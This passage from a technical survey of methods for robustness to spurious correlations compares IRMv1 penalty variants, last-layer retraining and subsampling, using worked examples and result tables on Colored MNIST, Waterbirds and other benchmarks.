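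$$g_e^2 \le 2L\delta \quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

The proof takes one gradient step of size $1/L$, which lowers the risk by at least $g_e^2/(2L)$. If $g_e^2$ were larger than $2L\delta$, the step would make the risk negative. For squared error, this argument gives the same bound as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality did for a model that nearly fits its data.

Yoshida and Slavakis interpret the theorem as a warning about training environments that are too similar. But the inequality does not measure similarity, and similar environments matter only because a spurious feature can then achieve a low loss in all of them.

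Their remedy is to imitate environments that are missing from the training data. The ordinary IRMv1 penalty averages the derivatives over an environment's examples and then squares the result. The new one squares each example's derivative before averaging:

$$J_e = \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x), y)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

This average is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the $J_e$ corresponds to a mixture of environments. A negative weight on one environment extrapolates beyond the training data without generating new examples. The penalty in the "mm" version of the method is the largest weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 and are each at least $\alpha_{\min}$. With two environments and $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, this is $2\max_e J_e - \min_e J_e$. The penalty in the "v" version is the sum of the $J_e$ plus $\gamma$ times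 their variance.

Squaring first changes what the penalty measures. An example is a digit rule and a colour rule on Colored MNIST that both output log-odds of $\pm1.10$, the best scale for the digit rule.

| Penalty | Digit rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, both environments | 0 | 0.030 |
| $J_e$, first environment | 0.226 | 0.196 |
| $J_e$, second environment | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| "mm" with $\alpha_{\min} = -1$ | 0.226 | 0.256 |
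| "v" with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.453 | 0.333 |

Under IRMv1, the digit rule's positive and negative derivatives cancel. Once squared, they cannot cancel, so the digit rule is penalised for its unavoidable errors on flipped labels. Colour makes fewer errors in training, so its $J_e$ is lower in both environments. The "mm" penalty favours the digit rule here only when $\alpha_{\min}$ is below about $-0.5$, and the "v" penalty favours colour throughout the range of $\gamma$ that Yoshida and Slavakis tried on images.

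The new penalty also vanishes when a model fits every example with a large margin. When the model's outputs are small, each example adds about a quarter of its squared output to the penalty, whatever its label or environment. The penalty then mostly limits the size of the outputs, as the margin-control losses do.

### Evidence for extrapolation

Yoshida and Slavakis tested the method on regressions with five causes and five effects of the label, using two environments with different noise levels and 1,000 examples from each. The correct weight on each cause was 1. The error in the table is the average squared distance from those weights, so a rule that ignores the causes has an error of 1.

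| Noise levels in the two environments | IRMv1 | "v" version | "mm" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The "mm" version's advantage is clear in the second row. In the first row, the difference between the methods is much smaller than IRMv1's standard deviation of 0.84 over three runs. In the third row, where the environments are most alike, none of the methods does better than ignoring the causes. These models had ten weights and could not interpolate the data, so the test is about similar environments rather than overfitting.

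The image experiments used ResNet-18. PACS and VLCS contain photographs and drawings from different sources, and Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with clothes. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| IRMv1, "v" version | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
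| IRMv1, "mm" version | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM, "v" version | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

The gains are clearest on Colored MNIST, at 2.5 to 3.4 points, and ERM still scores higher on PACS. For the two coloured datasets, the researchers chose the settings using validation data from the test environment. They also searched ten values of $\alpha_{\min}$ or $\gamma$, a parameter the original methods do not have. Since the "v" penalty does not favour the digit rule in the calculation above, its gain on Colored MNIST may come from smaller outputs rather than the imitated environments.

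### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the invariant one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Original test images (%) | Plain background (%) |
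|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even a network trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore propose deep feature reweighting, which freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all combinations of label and spurious attribute are equally common.

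Held-out images worked significantly better in the small set than reused training images. This makes sense if the network has memorised the exceptions in its training data, such as waterbirds on land. Its features can then make those training images look like ordinary waterbirds, but new exceptions have to be classified by features that carry over to new images.

The method assumes that someone can label the spurious attribute in the small set, which must be "unaffected by spurious features" (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). It also assumes that the last layer still represents the invariant feature. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, helped the Waterbirds networks meet this second assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using a simple digit stacked on top of a harder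 image. They could usually recover the harder feature from the last layer, but not when the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit always matched the label.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

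### Removing majority examples

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so that the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling also reverses the harm from larger models, so that increasing model size lowers both worst-group and average error.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with more elaborate methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They first illustrated how subsampling helps, using a linear model with one invariant feature, one spurious feature at four times its scale and 1,200 noise features. The model trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the minority. After subsampling, the model relied on the invariant feature. Reweighting the groups also worked, but only if training stopped at the right time.

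The researchers then tested the methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO's lead came mainly from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and subsampling reached 68.9%. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. When they balanced only the classes, which requires no attribute labels, subsampling averaged 69.6%, worse than ERM.

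Subsampling to balance the groups discards data. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, so reducing all four groups to that size keeps 224 of 4,795 images. Balancing also protects only against the attribute that defines the groups. The model can still use any other shortcut that is correlated with the label in the remaining images.

### Measuring the penalty on held-out data

Computing the IRMv1 penalty on held-out data can make it informative again, because memorising training images does not help with new ones. For example, the Colored MNIST network that uses colour and memorises the exceptions has a margin of 10 on every training image, so its penalty there is almost zero. If it is equally confident on new images, its margin is $-10$ on those whose colour contradicts the label, and the penalty rises to about 4.0 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second.

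However, a model can have a large held-out penalty without relying on a spurious feature. A network that reads only the digit with the same confidence is wrong on a quarter of the new images and has a penalty of about 6.25 in both environments because its outputs are too large. To distinguish overconfidence from reliance on a spurious feature, one can first rescale the outputs to fit the pooled held-out data as well as possible. The digit rule's penalty then falls to zero apart from sampling error, but the colour rule's stays at about 0.0075 in each environment.

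Choosing by accuracy on the same held-out images would favour the colour rule instead, which was the difficulty in DomainBed.

The held-out set also has to be large enough. For the rescaled colour rule, the derivative in the first environment is 0.087. Its standard error is about 0.022 with 1,000 images, but with 100 images it is about 0.069, nearly as large as the derivative itself.

Reusing the same held-out set can undo its benefit if training updates many weights to reduce the held-out penalty, because the model can then memorise those examples too. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, so logistic regression can fit 224 balanced images exactly, which is one reason to regularise the new layer. Wald and colleagues' two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by fitting only two coefficients to the held-out data.

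Choosing among many finished models has a similar but slower effect. Suppose every candidate relies on colour and each environment has 100 held-out images. If the candidates' sampling errors were independent, about one in 120 would have an estimated derivative within 0.02 of zero in both environments by luck. Models tested on the same images tend to share their errors, so a lucky result would usually take more attempts, but large searches make many. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings per method and could stop after any of 360 passes through Waterbirds, giving 18,000 combinations. Their final accuracies come from separate test images, so the search does not inflate them directly, but it can still select a model that was lucky on the validation set. Both problems can be avoided by using separate sets of examples to fit the last layer, choose the settings and report the result.

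### Requirements and large weights

The methods differ in the labels and data they need, and in whether they help when the invariant rule requires large weights. In the table, "held-out data" means data needed to fit the model, not to choose its settings.

| Method | Labels needed besides the class | Held-out data | Invariant rule with large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature limit (Sparse IRM's linear version) | environment | no | easier to reach if few features carry the signal |
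| Hard thresholding | environment | no | easier if the feature survives the early steps |
| L1 projection | environment | no | excluded if the limit is too low |
| Distribution extrapolation | environment | no | no direct help |
| Bayesian IRM | environment | no | no direct help |
| Two-stage algorithm | environment | yes | easier, since only two coefficients need fitting |
| Last-layer retraining | spurious attribute, in the balanced set | yes | easier if examples outnumber features |
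| Subsampling | spurious attribute | no | easier relative to the spurious rule, but not to memorisation |
| Margin-control losses | none | no | less reward for larger margins, but no guarantee |

Limiting the number of features helps because a weight of 10 counts the same towards the limit as a weight of 0.1, and because memorisation requires many features. Last-layer retraining can help when the held-out set is balanced and its examples clearly outnumber the features. The layer then usually cannot memorise the exceptions, and the spurious feature by itself does not predict the label, so a weakly regularised layer can put a large weight on a small invariant feature. Subsampling leaves the noise directions in place, and in the ten-point version of the 100-point example, memorisation still accounted for about nine-tenths of each margin.

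Methods that need few attribute labels for training may need more to choose their settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, the seven methods they compared lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points of average worst-group accuracy.
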